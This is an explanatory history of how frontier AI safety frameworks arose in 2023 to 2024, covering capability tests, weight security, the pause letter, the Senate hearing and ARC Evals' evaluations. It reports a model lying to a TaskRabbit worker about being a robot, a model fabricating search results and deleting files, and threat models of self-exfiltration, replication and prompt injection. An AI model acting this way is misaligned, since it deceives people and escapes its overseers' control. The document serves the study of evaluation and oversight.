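# How the first frontier AI safety frameworks came about, 2023 to 2024

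## What a frontier safety framework is

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Its core is a promise to hold a model back if the model can do a specific dangerous thing and the matching protection does not exist yet. Companies publish these documents under various titles, including "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

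Four organisations wrote the founding texts of the format between September 2023 and May 2024. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that build frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the best in existence. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. The fourth, ARC Evals, studied whether AI models could do dangerous things and did not build frontier models itself. It began as the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, became independent in late 2023, and is now called METR.

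- 19 September 2023: Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 1.0
- 26 September 2023: ARC Evals, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a general proposal for any developer to adopt
- 18 December 2023: OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*
- 17 May 2024: Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 1.0

The first two dates are a little misleading about who had the idea. In its policy, Anthropic (2023) thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration" and described its commitments as following the spirit of a framework that ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano were already developing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) names only the three companies above as having released detailed policies before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to test their models for severe risks and guard against them.

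### Models, weights and scaling

Most of these models are large language models. Each consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. In training, computers feed the model passages of text, have it predict what comes next, and adjust the weights slightly after each round to improve the predictions. The model acquires whatever helps it predict text, which can include rules of chemistry and good programming habits that nobody wrote in. Further training, known as fine-tuning, then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

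The weights are what all this expense buys, and they are a computer file. Whoever copies them has the model.

Scaling means making models more capable by making the whole process bigger or better. Anthropic used the word for any broad increase in capability, whether from more computation or improved algorithms. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a September 2023 proposal from METR, then called ARC Evals, used it more broadly, to include better tools, prompts and fine-tuning.

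When developers scale up a model by using more computation, its average error at predicting text tends to fall along a smooth curve, and they can estimate that error before starting an expensive training run. But the average covers everything from recipes to computer code, so developers can learn little from it about whether the finished model will be able to break into a server or talk a novice through a laboratory procedure. A particular skill can improve a lot even when the average improves only slightly. In 2023, Anthropic judged that Claude 2, its model at the time, posed no significant risk of catastrophe. It could not tell how much the risk would change with further scaling, and it thought there was a real chance that the next generation of models would pose a significant one.

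A model's capabilities remain uncertain even after training, because people keep discovering better ways to use it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) describes a hypothetical case in which staff discover a much more effective way of prompting, redo their estimates, and find that the next model will probably reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk within six months. Anthropic wrote that it is "not currently possible to truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models".

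Developers do make forecasts. Anthropic said it would make internal ones before each training run, though it added that they were "not hard commitments", and Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, mention a Google DeepMind study that included predictions from expert forecasters. But no company proposed to rely on forecasts alone, and forecasting remained difficult after the first frameworks were published. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still gave "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as the reason safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Because a developer can't work out beforehand exactly what a model will be able to do, it has to keep testing the model to choose the right safeguards.

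### Testing for dangerous abilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. OpenAI sketched one in which trained biologists try to write instructions for developing a dangerous pathogen, some using only a search engine and others also using the model, and evaluators check whether the model made any difference.

Evaluators need to know what a model can do, which may differ from how it normally behaves. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still know a great deal about them. Evaluators therefore need elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to get a model's best performance in a test. They might, for example, retrain a copy of the model so that it no longer refuses, then ask it the biology questions. Poor elicitation makes a dangerous model look safe, and evaluators can't detect the mistake from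 the test result alone. They test separately, with refusals and filters switched back on, to see whether the safeguards work. OpenAI built its framework around these two kinds of test, with one rating for a model before safeguards (pre-mitigation risk) and another after them (post-mitigation risk).

Developers usually decide when to test a model by how much its effective compute has grown. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. If a developer uses twice the computation with a method that is twice as efficient, effective compute quadruples. A developer who counted only chips and hours would see a doubling and might put off a test that was already due.

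A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI set one of its thresholds in 2023 at the ability to help someone who has taken an introductory university biology course create a biological threat. Companies now report that their models have crossed such thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of 1 September 2026, announced that the model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity under a later version of the company's framework. According to OpenAI, a suitably equipped Astra can find previously unknown security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and develop attacks on them, without a human directing each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that designation, which requires stronger safeguards.

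### The common logic in four steps

The founding texts differ considerably in their vocabulary and numbers, but they share a basic procedure. It is easiest to follow with biological weapons as the example.

1. Name a danger. The developer works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as by walking a would-be terrorist through the making of a pathogen. Anthropic had in mind harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. All three companies listed biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own.
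2. Set a threshold. The developer decides how much ability would make the danger real, and which safeguards a model with that ability would need. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) defines each threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have in order to cause the harm.
3. Test at intervals. Evaluators examine the model while it is still growing as well as when it is finished. OpenAI planned to test whenever effective compute had more than doubled, Anthropic at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed for every sixfold one.
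4. Hold back until the safeguard exists. If the tests show that the model has reached the threshold, or is about to, and the protections are not in place, the developer stops training the model or delays its release, whichever the missing protection calls for. Work resumes once the protection is ready.

The pause has no fixed date and no fixed length. If the tests never find anything, training never stops.

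A model can cross a dangerous threshold between one test and the next, so developers set a warning threshold below the level they consider dangerous. The gap between the two is called the safety buffer. Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold buffer. A model just below the warning threshold at one test would be at about a sixth of the dangerous level. By the next test it would be at about two thirds, which is high enough to trigger the warning but still below the dangerous level. This works only if the developer can roughly estimate where the dangerous level lies, which is hard to do.

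So the procedure depends most on its third step. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, the rest of the procedure never starts, and if they keep raising false alarms, a company will be tempted to explain them away. METR acknowledged in its 2023 proposal that the science of such evaluations was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that reliably caught the early signs without constant false alarms.

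### Having a model and offering it to users

A powerful model creates risk both when its developer merely has it and when people use it, and these two situations call for different protections.

Possessing a model is risky because someone may steal the weights. A thief can run the model on other machines, out of reach of the developer's filters and monitoring, and can remove the refusals that came from fine-tuning. Anthropic thought that removing them would almost certainly cost less than one per cent of what the original training had cost. The model itself may also escape during work inside the company. The worry here is autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), the ability to get resources, make copies of itself and cope with new obstacles without human help. METR warned that such a system might be impractical to shut down if even a few people supported it.

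Offering a model to users is also risky because some of them will ask it for help with terrible things. Developers can reduce this risk by training the model to refuse, monitoring for suspicious requests and limiting access to vetted customers. These measures don't address the risk from a stolen copy, and protecting a computer centre against theft doesn't stop a customer from asking the model about nerve agents. Anthropic called the two sets of protections containment measures and deployment measures. OpenAI called them containment measures and deployment mitigations, and Google DeepMind called them security mitigations and deployment mitigations.

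The protections are also needed at different times. A model can be stolen once it is trained, or even partway through training, so security has to be ready before the dangerous ability appears. Safeguards on use can wait until someone is about to use the model. METR wrote that if a model could help with biological weapons, a developer unable to prevent misuse would have to refrain from deploying it, even to its own staff. If the developer could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the existing weights as well as it could and build no more models with that ability until its security was adequate.

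Some companies publish their models' weights so that anyone can run and modify the models. This removes the distinction, because everyone then has the model. Google DeepMind noted that releasing the weights may allow people to remove any safeguard the developer has built in.

### Voluntary documents, since replaced

All four founding texts were voluntary, and each of the three companies chose its own thresholds, arranged its own tests and kept the power to change the rules. Anthropic required board approval for any change. OpenAI called its framework "a living document", and Google DeepMind expected its version to "evolve substantially". California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI counts the companies' frameworks among the foundations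 of that law, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

The three company documents of 2023 and 2024 are no longer in force. Anthropic issued a second version of its policy in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released a third, which it still described as a "voluntary framework", and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the beta in April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its rules again by August 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) had reached version 3.1 by April 2026.

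## Public alarm and the first government demands, March to August 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March 2023. Within three months, the heads of the leading AI companies had publicly named human extinction as a risk of their technology, and one of them had told the US Senate that powerful models should have to pass safety tests before release. No company had yet published a rule saying which test results would lead it to withhold a model.

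### The letter asking for a pause

The best-known response to GPT-4 was an open letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable but did not suggest how to verify it. If the companies did not act quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. It complained that the laboratories were in "an out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators did not understand (quoted in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, 2023).

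Kahn (2023) reported on 29 March that more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, also signed. The Decoder reported that three DeepMind researchers had signed, so some signatories were asking their own employer to stop. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of current AI who had also signed, put the total at about 27,000 by mid-May.

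The institute was less clear about which models the pause covered. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, it described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4", and stressed that it was not asking anyone to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. But a larger model is not always more powerful, and capabilities were hard to predict, so a company acting in good faith might not have known whether the pause applied to its next training run. The institute had also based the limit on the best existing model, regardless of what that model could do, so a laboratory would have had to stop at GPT-4 even if the next model turned out to be harmless.

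Microsoft and Google did not reply to a reporter's questions about the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to it in the Senate in May.

### Altman before the Senate

On 16 May, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman and other technology executives had been to the White House earlier that month, and that there was no immediate sign Congress would write sweeping new rules for AI.

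In his opening statement, Altman proposed licences and tests for AI models "above a threshold of capabilities" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). He became more specific when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman said he would create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke the licence. He would also set safety standards based on dangerous-capability evaluations, which a model would have to pass before release. Finally, he would require audits by independent experts, so that the company and the agency were not the only ones judging whether a model met the standards.

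Altman's example of such a test was whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", that is, copy itself and get out of the company's computers. This is the core of what the frameworks later called autonomous replication. Altman presented it to the Senate as an ordinary item on a checklist and promised Senator Kennedy's office a long list of other tests.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman which models would need a licence. Altman said the easiest threshold to set was the amount of computation used in training, though the figure would have to change as methods improved. He preferred a threshold based on a model's capabilities, which he thought would be harder to define but more accurate. Asked for examples, he named the ability to manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents. He said less capable models, including those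 of start-ups, individual researchers and the open-source community, would face lighter rules.

The senators were friendly but disagreed with one another. Richard Durbin could not remember large companies ever before pleading with Congress to regulate them, and summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". Lindsey Graham immediately supported licensing. He pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license, and he wanted an agency that could put a careless AI company out of business. He was baffled when Montgomery said that existing regulators could handle much of the regulation and that the law should govern particular uses of AI. Peter Welch had concluded that Congress could never keep up with technology and needed an agency that could.

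Mazie Hirono, however, could not imagine a licensing scheme for something so vast. Altman replied that he was thinking less of current models than of the far more powerful ones he expected later. Josh Hawley said that industries usually end up controlling the agencies that supervise them, and suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, thought that even if Congress created ten new agencies, the companies would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientists.

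Altman left the hearing with broad sympathy but no prospect of a law. Blumenthal had also asked the industry to act voluntarily. In his opening remarks, he said it "doesn't have to wait for Congress" and hoped it would take the kind of voluntary action that social media companies had mostly failed to take. He returned to the point near the end, and Montgomery agreed. Altman had already told the subcommittee that companies had their own responsibility regardless of what Congress did.

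Hawley also asked the witnesses whether the people calling for a six-month moratorium were right. Marcus had signed the letter, but he said he was most concerned with delaying the release of untested systems to something like 100 million people, and wasn't sure that training had to stop. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Altman said that OpenAI had waited more than six months between finishing GPT-4 and releasing it, was not training a successor, and had no plans to start in the next six months.

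By that account, the pause would have disrupted little of OpenAI's work, at least on its main line of models. Altman rejected it anyway, because he didn't see what anyone would do when the six months were up. He wanted standards that a model has to pass, "not a calendar-clock pause". He expected that OpenAI would one day find something it didn't understand and need to stop, but it had not yet found anything like that.

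This is close to the reasoning behind the safety frameworks, though whether it is an adequate substitute for a general pause became disputed in the autumn. Altman did not say which finding would make OpenAI stop. A company that promises to stop if it finds something worrying, but doesn't define that in advance, can always decide later that a finding isn't worrying enough.

### One sentence about extinction

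On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a text that the company heads could sign. Its single sentence calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The centre said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared that concern.

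Altman signed, as did Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the heads of the other two companies that would soon write safety frameworks. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post from the day of publication, also lists Bengio, his fellow Turing laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and executives from Microsoft and Google, and notes Meta's absence. The centre confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

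This text got signatures that the March letter did not because it made no specific request, whereas the letter called on the laboratories to do something on a set date that would have interrupted their work. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility in its headline that the warning was a marketing ploy. The suspicion was understandable, since a product that might end the world sounds very powerful, but Hinton and Bengio had no chatbot to sell. Whatever the executives' motive, they had compared their own work to nuclear war and were bound to be asked what they were doing about the danger. In June 2023 none of the three companies had a detailed public answer.

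### A plan for regulation

In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out what regulation might look like in much more detail than Altman had. The 24 researchers who wrote it included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as people from universities and think-tanks, though they did not write on behalf of their employers. They defined "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Some of them would have preferred to define it by capability alone, because otherwise a regulator has to judge how dangerous a model is before knowing whether the rules apply to it.

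They saw three reasons why ordinary regulation would not work well for such models.

- **Unexpected capabilities.** A dangerous ability can appear without warning, even after release. Users had discovered, for instance, that a model often does much better if one simply asks it to reason step by step.
- **Deployment safety.** Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use. Users find prompts that get around its refusals, and attackers can hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read and obey.
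- **Proliferation.** Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but running a copy is far cheaper. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites.

Many proposed rules dealt with AI where it is used, such as in a police force or a power station. Such rules could miss a model that is dangerous while still inside the developer's company, or one that a criminal has downloaded. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted regulation to start during development and continue after release.

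Their proposed regime had three building blocks. Experts from industry, universities and civil society would develop safety standards. Regulators would learn what companies were doing through reporting duties, audits and whistleblower protection. Governments would also need a way to make companies comply, which could range from voluntary certification to fines to licences. They called self-regulation an important first step but thought it would probably be insufficient.

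Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to invest in standards immediately and to keep licensing for the highest-risk activities, if evidence of large-scale danger appeared and gentler measures looked inadequate. A licence certifies that its holder meets a standard, and in mid-2023 no adequate standard existed. Tests for dangerous abilities were still largely improvised and depended heavily on the skill and judgement of whoever ran them. A government that wrote such tests into law too early might freeze them in a poor form, and could burden models that did not yet pose severe risks. If licensing did become necessary, developers might need a licence to train a model as well as to release it, because a model could be stolen before release. American law already requires builders of experimental aircraft to get a special certificate before testing them.

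They also drafted a first set of standards. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities and for how well people can control them, have outside experts check the results, and repeat a lighter version of the assessment regularly after release, perhaps every three months. The results would decide what happened to the model:

| What the assessment finds | Example | What the developer does |
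|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school biology questions | Releases it without special restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific papers as well as a human but has no new ideas | Keeps the weights from high-risk parties and watches closely, perhaps for a year |
| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps to design vaccines and could also help to design pathogens that evade them | Adds strong safeguards, such as identity checks on users and bans on certain applications |
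| Severe risks it cannot reliably reduce | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Does not release it, protects it from theft, and considers deleting it |

The table contains much of what appeared in the later frameworks, two months before Anthropic published the first of them. The last row goes further than a pause and has the developer consider destroying its own model. The examples are only illustrations, however, and the choice between the third and fourth rows depends on whether safeguards work with "sufficiently high confidence", which someone would still have to define.

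### Whether licensing protects the incumbents

Licensing favors established companies, because a company with a leading model, a legal department and a good relationship with the regulator can get a licence more easily than a newcomer. At the hearing, Marcus had warned of rules that make government look busy but "just keep out the little players". The objection was especially strong against OpenAI's proposals, and it also applies to a paper with several authors from the leading companies.

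Anderljung and colleagues conceded that regulation can strengthen incumbents and that a licensing regime could concentrate power in the companies that hold the licences. They also acknowledged that a regulator that depends on industry for expertise may come to adopt its views. To limit these problems, they proposed applying the rules only to a small set of very capable models, subsidising the compliance costs of smaller organisations, and giving governments the power to act against abuses of market dominance. They also argued that small companies can build products on a model with more confidence if its developer deals with its dangers. Altman had similarly told the Senate that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

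The reply works well for a small company that uses someone else's model, but less well for one that wants to train a rival model, which is the kind of competitor an incumbent would most want to keep out. Such a company needs a great deal of money anyway, so the cost of a licence may not stop it, but a regulator can by refusing the licence. Altman saw an advantage in having few companies at the frontier because they would be easier to watch, which is a reasonable safety argument but also one an incumbent would be expected to make.

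The American public seemed open to requiring approval for some AI systems. Anderljung and colleagues cite a poll of January 2022 in which 52 per cent supported a regulator that approves certain AI systems in advance, much as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines, and a later survey that found 70 per cent support. These figures don't show support for the March letter, since people can favour approval without wanting AI development to slow down. The paper also cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom agreed that laboratories should pause development if "sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". The sample was small, and the statement was easy to agree with because respondents did not have to say which capabilities those were.

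Anderljung and colleagues expected developers to try out safety practices first, which could then become standards and eventually law. A company that published a workable practice early therefore had a good chance of shaping the rules that would later bind everyone. That opportunity may have motivated companies to write down their practices as much as the public alarm did.

### The White House commitments

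On 21 July 2023, without waiting for legislation, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Where the commitments concerned particular models, they covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. In March, the Future of Life Institute had asked companies to stop at roughly this threshold. The seven companies instead promised precautions for models beyond it.

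The companies promised to test such models before release, using both their own staff and outside experts. The tests would cover, among other things, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to copy itself, which Altman had described to Kennedy in May. The companies also promised to treat the weights of unreleased models as core intellectual property, to restrict access to employees who needed it, and to guard against theft by insiders. They promised to share information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They intended to keep these promises until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

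These promises were useful and more concrete than anything the Senate had obtained. But the companies named no capability threshold, and no test result that would oblige them to stop training or delay a release. A company could test a model, find that it gave real help to someone making a pathogen, share that finding with the government, and release the model the following week without breaking the specific commitments on testing, security or information sharing.

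## ARC Evals and the proposal of responsible scaling policies

The companies that made promises at the White House in July 2023 had not said which test result would make them stop. ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), had been working on that problem since late 2022. Its leader, Beth Barnes, recalled in the AXRP interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) that she, Paul Christiano and Hjalmar Wijk had been trying to work out what an AI company could sensibly commit to, and where tests for dangerous abilities would fit in. Christiano ran ARC and advised the team. The team's home page from that period described it as a small group doing "early-stage and experimental" work, with OpenAI and Anthropic as partners.

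### Testing GPT-4 and Claude

The team concentrated on the danger of a model copying itself and keeping itself running. In a 2023 talk, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes argued that many of the ways a model might cause a catastrophe include a stage in which it spreads to more computers and becomes hard to shut down. She also expected models to gain this ability before more exotic ones. A model that could rapidly improve itself, for example, should first be able to make a small change to its own code without breaking it, and the models of the time mostly couldn't.

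Barnes's example was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4. The team asked it to improve the program it was acting through. One copy of the model told a second copy to find a certain term in the code. The second copy ran a search that returned nothing, claimed to have found matches, and sent back a made-up summary. The model also tended to delete all the files on the server it was running on. These failures did not entirely reassure Barnes, because a few years earlier it would hardly have made sense to ask whether a language model could replicate itself, and now she could list the steps at which it failed.

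OpenAI gave the team early access to several versions of GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, the testers connected the model to a simple program that executed its code and showed it the results. They tried it on tasks such as phishing a particular person (tricking them into giving up a password), installing another language model on a new server, and hiding its traces. They found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself, getting resources, and avoiding shutdown.

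GPT-4 had a lot of human help. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, Barnes explained that the team had no good way to connect the model to the web, so a person acted as its browser, clicking on things and describing pages on request. Sometimes the testers had it propose several actions and chose the best one, or corrected a fact it had invented. They were not allowed to fine-tune the model, so they used this help to guess how it would perform if someone did. Barnes was impressed by how quickly GPT-4 understood the complicated set-up, but it was bad at applying what it knew. For example, it could write a detailed plan for a phishing campaign, but would then send the email before building the website it linked to.

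The best-known part of the test involved TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked GPT-4, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had told the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit account and suggested hiring a worker. The episode is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could invent a lie when one helped with the task, but weak evidence that it could have thought up the whole scheme.

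The team had to test an earlier version of GPT-4 than the one OpenAI released. The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and OpenAI acknowledged that both improvements were relevant to some of the weaknesses the testers had found in the earlier one. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that reliably judging the risk would require ARC to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning.

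The team, now called METR, published less about Claude. It lists an update on its GPT-4 and Claude evaluations dated 17 March 2023. On its old home page, it reported that even the most capable public models seemed unable to take fairly basic steps towards autonomous replication, and that it had not yet completed what it considered an authoritative evaluation of any model.

### Four agents and twelve tasks

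In August, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) published a fuller account, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They built four agents by combining versions of GPT-4 and Claude with software that let the models act on a computer. Each agent attempted the same twelve tasks once. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones.

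The tasks tested separate parts of what the team now called autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). In one, an agent had to write a new language-model agent. In another, it had to write a script that would restart the agent whenever its machine rebooted. Kinniment and colleagues did not release an agent to see whether it could survive on its own. Testing the parts separately was safer and made the results easier to interpret, since a failure pointed to a particular missing skill. But someone then had to judge what the separate results implied about an agent's overall capacity for ARA.

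Kinniment and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that casual users who could not fine-tune the tested models would get close to ARA. But if a developer scaled up effective compute a hundredfold, their results would give no good assurance that the new model would fall short of ARA, unless someone also tested it partway through training. Even fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose might produce much more competent agents. They had already seen a smaller improvement of this kind, when the agent using the released GPT-4 completed three more tasks than the one using an early version.

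*ARC Evals new report*, the announcement that accompanied the paper, called the work a pilot study. The team found nothing alarming, but learned that a reassuring test result goes out of date as soon as the developer builds a better model. A company that wanted to rely on such tests would therefore have to commit to repeating them and decide in advance what it would do when a model succeeded at the tasks being tested.

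### From a common standard to a format

The team first wanted one set of rules for every company. In June 2023 Barnes said it was drafting standards that used the ability to replicate autonomously as the threshold. A developer could scale up a model more capable than GPT-4 only if evaluators had found that model to be below the threshold, or if the developer could publish some other argument that the larger model would be safe. Even then, the developer should scale in fairly small steps and test at each one. Barnes wanted companies to test before building a much larger model as well as before releasing one, because internal use could be almost as risky as public use.

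Barnes thought companies might agree because people who think dangerous AI is far off can promise to stop if it appears without expecting to have to. Once a good standard existed and some friendly companies had signed up to it, she thought, governments could make it mandatory, and officials would be glad not to have to write it themselves. She hoped for a modest gain, perhaps a year or so of extra time when researchers could use very capable models to work on safety.

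The common standard proved too hard to write because, as Barnes told AXRP in 2024, the companies differed too much in what they could easily do. Google already had teams and isolated machines for protecting Gmail data, whereas OpenAI had no such team. Smaller companies might find it easier to study a model's abilities closely than to monitor every use of it. A rule that allowed for these differences would have needed many exceptions, and a simple one would have been far too strict for some companies. The team therefore decided that each company should set its own limits, and hoped that public pressure would improve them over time.

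Letting each company write its own policy made adoption much easier, but it also made the policies harder to compare. A company either meets a common standard or doesn't. Without one, a weak policy can carry the same name as a strong one, and outsiders have to read both closely to tell them apart.

### Why Anthropic published first

Anthropic's policy came out a week before the team's general proposal. Nobody involved has explained the order in detail, but Barnes's account makes it fairly easy to understand. The team had been discussing the idea with several companies and helping them through the practical obstacles, and Anthropic finished first. A company with a finished policy has no reason to wait for a general description of such policies before publishing its own. Anthropic also wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it had published its policy because it wanted all frontier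 developers to adopt one.

Barnes said that Anthropic had done some of its thinking independently, but she believed that the central idea, a commitment not to scale beyond a stated red line, came mostly from her team. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework that had inspired its own.

METR credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design. It thanked Holden Karnofsky, another adviser to the team, and Chris Painter, who led its policy work, for help with framing and language. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) described his part as working with the team to develop and pitch the basic idea.

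### The five components

As the team defined it, a responsible scaling policy (RSP) states what level of AI capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep using or scaling up its models until those protections improve. A list of tests or a general promise to be careful does not meet this definition alone.

The team thought a good policy should have five components. The first four examples below come from its discussion of biological weapons, and the last from its discussion of competition between companies.

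| Component | What the developer has to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Which observed abilities would make further scaling unsafe | The model can walk a would-be terrorist through biology protocols |
| Protections | Which safeguards it needs to contain the risk | Users cannot get the model's help with a weapon, and thieves cannot take the weights |
| Evaluation | How it will catch the early warning signs promptly | It regularly tests its models for the ability to help develop biological weapons |
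| Response | Whether it is prepared to pause, and how it will handle a dangerous model in the meantime | It secures the weights as well as it can and develops no more such models until its security is good enough |
| Accountability | How others can check that it keeps its word, and how it may change the policy | If it continues despite the danger, it tells its employees, its board and the state authorities |

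In its example for limits, the team suggested that a developer might apply these protections to any system with "strong capabilities in this area", but left companies to decide how strong. A company could fill in all five rows and still never have to act if it set that level very high.

### Two dangers and the safeguards they need

The team gave two illustrations, which it described as best guesses. In the first, a model makes expertise in biological weapons widely available, and the developer needs both security against theft and restrictions on use. A developer that has both can offer the model to the public. The team also expected such a model to be very useful, for instance in medical research.

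The second illustration is a model capable of ARA. Criminals or a hostile state could use it as a computer worm that spreads by persuading people to let it in as well as by exploiting software flaws, and it might grow to millions of copies. Here the team focused almost entirely on security, because the model itself might copy its weights to outside computers. In the longer run, a developer might instead show that the model is aligned, so that it reliably does what people intend. Society might also learn to contain such systems, perhaps by using other AI systems to keep them in check. Until then, a developer without strong enough security would have to confine the model to extremely secure settings, pause further development, or both.

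The team also mentioned a worse case, in which a model might cause human extinction or automate AI research so that such a model soon followed. Adequate protection could then depend on scientific advances that nobody knew how to make, and the team suggested that a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause. A company that accepted this could be unable to build its next product for years.

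### An agreement between the worried and the sceptical

The team gave three arguments for its proposal. The first was that people who disagree about the danger of AI can support the same policy without first settling their disagreement. People who expect dangerous abilities soon will want a rule that stops development when those abilities appear, while people who think such fears are overblown expect the tests to find nothing, so the rule should restrict them very little.

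The argument depends on both sides trusting the test. METR noted in a parenthesis that developers would stop in the right cases "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" The worried person fears that a test will miss something, while the sceptic fears repeated false alarms. With a poor test, a developer can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, so the two people begin to disagree.

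ARC Evals listed the immaturity of the tests as a downside of its proposal, along with the risk that people would misunderstand how much an adequate policy had to contain. It still thought RSPs were clearly better than the status quo. But it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and on 26 October it revised the text to make clear that it was not offering RSPs as a substitute for regulation.

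ARC Evals had good reason for doubt after its experience with GPT-4. Its first tests had used weaker versions than the one OpenAI released, and it had to guess at the effect of fine-tuning. In 2024 Barnes told AXRP that the biggest obstacle to setting a safety buffer was the lack of a good scale for measuring danger. She also thought that tests would lose much of their value once a model could run many copies of itself and spend far more than evaluators' limited budgets on searching for its hidden abilities, because it might discover some that they had missed.

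A further problem, which better science would not solve, is that the company that runs the tests is also the one that has to stop if the result is bad. According to GovAI, one reason Anthropic gave for rewriting its policy in February 2026 was that the old version had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. The first argument therefore explains very well why both camps might sign such a policy, but it is a much weaker reason to expect the policy to protect anyone.

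### Setting priorities and practising for regulation

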